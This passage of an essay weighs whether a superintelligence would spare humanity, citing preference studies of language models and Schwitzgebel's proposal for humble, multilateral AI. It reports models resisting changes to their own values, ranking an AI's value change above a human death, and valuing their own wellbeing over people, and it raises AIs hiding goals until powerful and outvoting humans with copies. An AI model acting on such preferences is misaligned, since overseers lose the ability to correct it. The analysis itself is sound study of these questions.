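of its full amount. The chance that humans will someday impress an alien civilisation would hardly influence it. The paperclips it could make in that distant future would hardly influence it either. Turchin's wagers work best on an agent that takes tiny chances and distant rewards seriously, and such an agent also has the most reason to take the Earth.

Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be catastrophic. Image generators trained on photographs rarely produce a face without a nose, and an AI might learn human values about as accurately. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI might hide an unwanted goal until it had power, whereas anyone can see a missing nose. Grace acknowledges this possibility and says such an AI's values could be arbitrarily different from those its training aimed for.

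### A slight concern for people

An AI might spare people even if its values were not very close to ours. The researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have argued that even a little concern could be enough, because sparing people would take so little of its resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* develops this view, suggesting that training on human writing could leave an AI with about as much concern for people as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want to let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took few resources.

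Let w be the value the system places on humanity's survival, and k the value of what it gives up to ensure it, both as shares of everything it could achieve. It spares people if

w > k.

If w is one in a million, the system would give up the Earth's share of sunlight even if that share were 2,000 times larger. It would not give up the Earth's matter if the Solar System was all it could ever have. It might give up that matter if it expected to settle the roughly four billion galaxies that are reachable according to the essay, since one planet would then be a negligible part of the total.

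The essay also reverses the argument from usefulness. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing what farmers want. A mature superintelligence would get nothing from people, so it would have no reason to keep them in bad conditions and could make their lives as good as the resources it allotted them allowed. On this view, people would be better off with an AI that liked them a little and had no use for them than with one that used them without liking them. They would still lose almost everything else in the universe, so the essay calls this outcome disempowerment.

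One commenter on the essay called the balance very fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out. Another pointed out that an impatient AI might care more about using the Earth immediately than about humanity's long-term survival. A third returned to Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire's spare dollars. This commenter conceded that Jeff Bezos raised Apollo 11 engines from the sea and gave them to the Smithsonian, but argued that the people who benefit from a billionaire's generosity do not choose the gift.

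It therefore matters what the system cares about. In the same discussion, someone defending the essay conceded that a stingy system could keep genetic data and internet archives without even uploading people's minds, and later restart humanity with AIs posing as the first human society. That might satisfy a slight concern for the future of humanity, but everyone now alive would be killed. People would be safe only if the system cared about existing individuals and what they wanted.

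### What current models prefer

Whether training produces even a slight concern for people is partly an empirical matter. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time, and the researchers presented the pairs in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, so that the chance of a model choosing x over y is

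Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models also chose their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

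To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of N units of each good. Suppose a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese ones. One Japanese life then has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. This is roughly the rate they found for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

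These results bear on whether intelligence brings wisdom. More capable models had more similar values, as *The Superwisdom Thesis* would predict, and were more opposed to gaining power by force. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect the similarity comes from overlapping training data, and the models valued some human lives more than others, which does not suggest wisdom. More capable models were also less favourable to future changes in their values, which does not fit the prediction that a system will revise its goals as it improves.

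Later work casts doubt on the exact numbers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models 50 outcomes and asked them to choose between them, either while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no writing task. The overall rankings stayed very similar across these settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

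Other tests have found more stability in narrower choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' investment choices were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent on several standard tests of rationality. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' behaviour and their measured utilities for outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a named country. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working towards the ones it ranks highest.

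Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reduced this problem by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of tasks, some tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others creative, such as inventing metaphors. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a taste for novelty, though avoiding dull work is very different from wanting to study a civilisation.

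Two other findings count against the idea that AIs will find people fascinating or love the truth. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 questions designed to draw out what models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions that people had posted on Quora. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not welcome. The measured effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time.

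Anthropic has compared its models' preferences over 3,600 tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the results, Claude Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model in the comparison. It was also the first to show a clear preference for tasks that involve complexity and independent exploration. But liking complex work does not imply wanting to preserve complex things. A demolition engineer, for example, may enjoy demolishing the most complicated buildings.

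None of these experiments directly tests whether a model wants to preserve humans or complexity for its own sake. Trhlik and colleagues included mass extinction and nuclear war among their outcomes, but did not ask whether a model disliked these outcomes out of concern for people or because it had some use for them. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) covers topics such as shutdown, human oversight and engaging work. It also shows how much such tests can depend on the researcher, who worded six of its 15 outcomes.

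A better test would offer a model a choice between a living society, a complete archive of it and an artificial society that produced more information. Researchers could then tell the model that it had already learned everything useful from the living society. If it still chose to preserve that society, its reason would probably not be instrumental. Mazeika and colleagues ran a more limited test, using 20 scenarios in which one state leads to another with a given probability. Larger models tended to value the earlier states according to what they were likely to lead to, so researchers can at least sometimes distinguish what a model values as a means from what it values as an end.

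### Building in restraint

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel says openly that someone would have to design the necessary values into a superintelligence, so he doesn't have to assume them. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that superintelligence could well cause human extinction, but thinks developers could reduce the risk by making it humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system would take seriously the chance that it was wrong. A cautious one would test a change on a small scale before going further. A multilateral one would seek the approval of others, including humans and AIs of different designs, without manipulating them.

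He is partly worried about systems that act alone on their own calculations. Suppose 100 AIs each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the world would be better without humans. If any one of them can act on that conclusion, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If most of them have to agree, the chance is practically zero. This assumes they make different mistakes. A hundred copies with the same fault would all vote the same way, and current models share many of their errors.

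Schwitzgebel compares his proposal to Edmund Burke's preference for gradual change over revolution and to a Daoist respect for letting things be. A Daoist superintelligence might see humans as a nature lover sees wild animals. One commenter found this attitude dangerous because a nature lover may feel entitled to manage the animals or experiment on them. The commenter preferred the social side of the proposal, in which the system has to listen to people and take their views seriously.

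Caution alone can also go wrong. Grace gives the example of an AI that sees that people change little, concludes that they want everything to stay as it is, and suppresses their efforts to improve things. A cautious system would therefore have to distinguish its own changes from those people make for themselves.

Schwitzgebel thinks a superintelligence could probably be designed this way, but he does not give a method. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that developers can change a model's values. They retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to new scenarios. Making restraint last in a system that can redesign itself would require much more.

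The paperclip maximizer would not adopt this restraint on its own. It might doubt its forecasts and test its factories carefully, but it would ask for human approval only when doing so led to more paperclips. The design would also have to specify whose approval counts, because a system that could create a million AIs could use their votes to outvote the people it was meant to consult.
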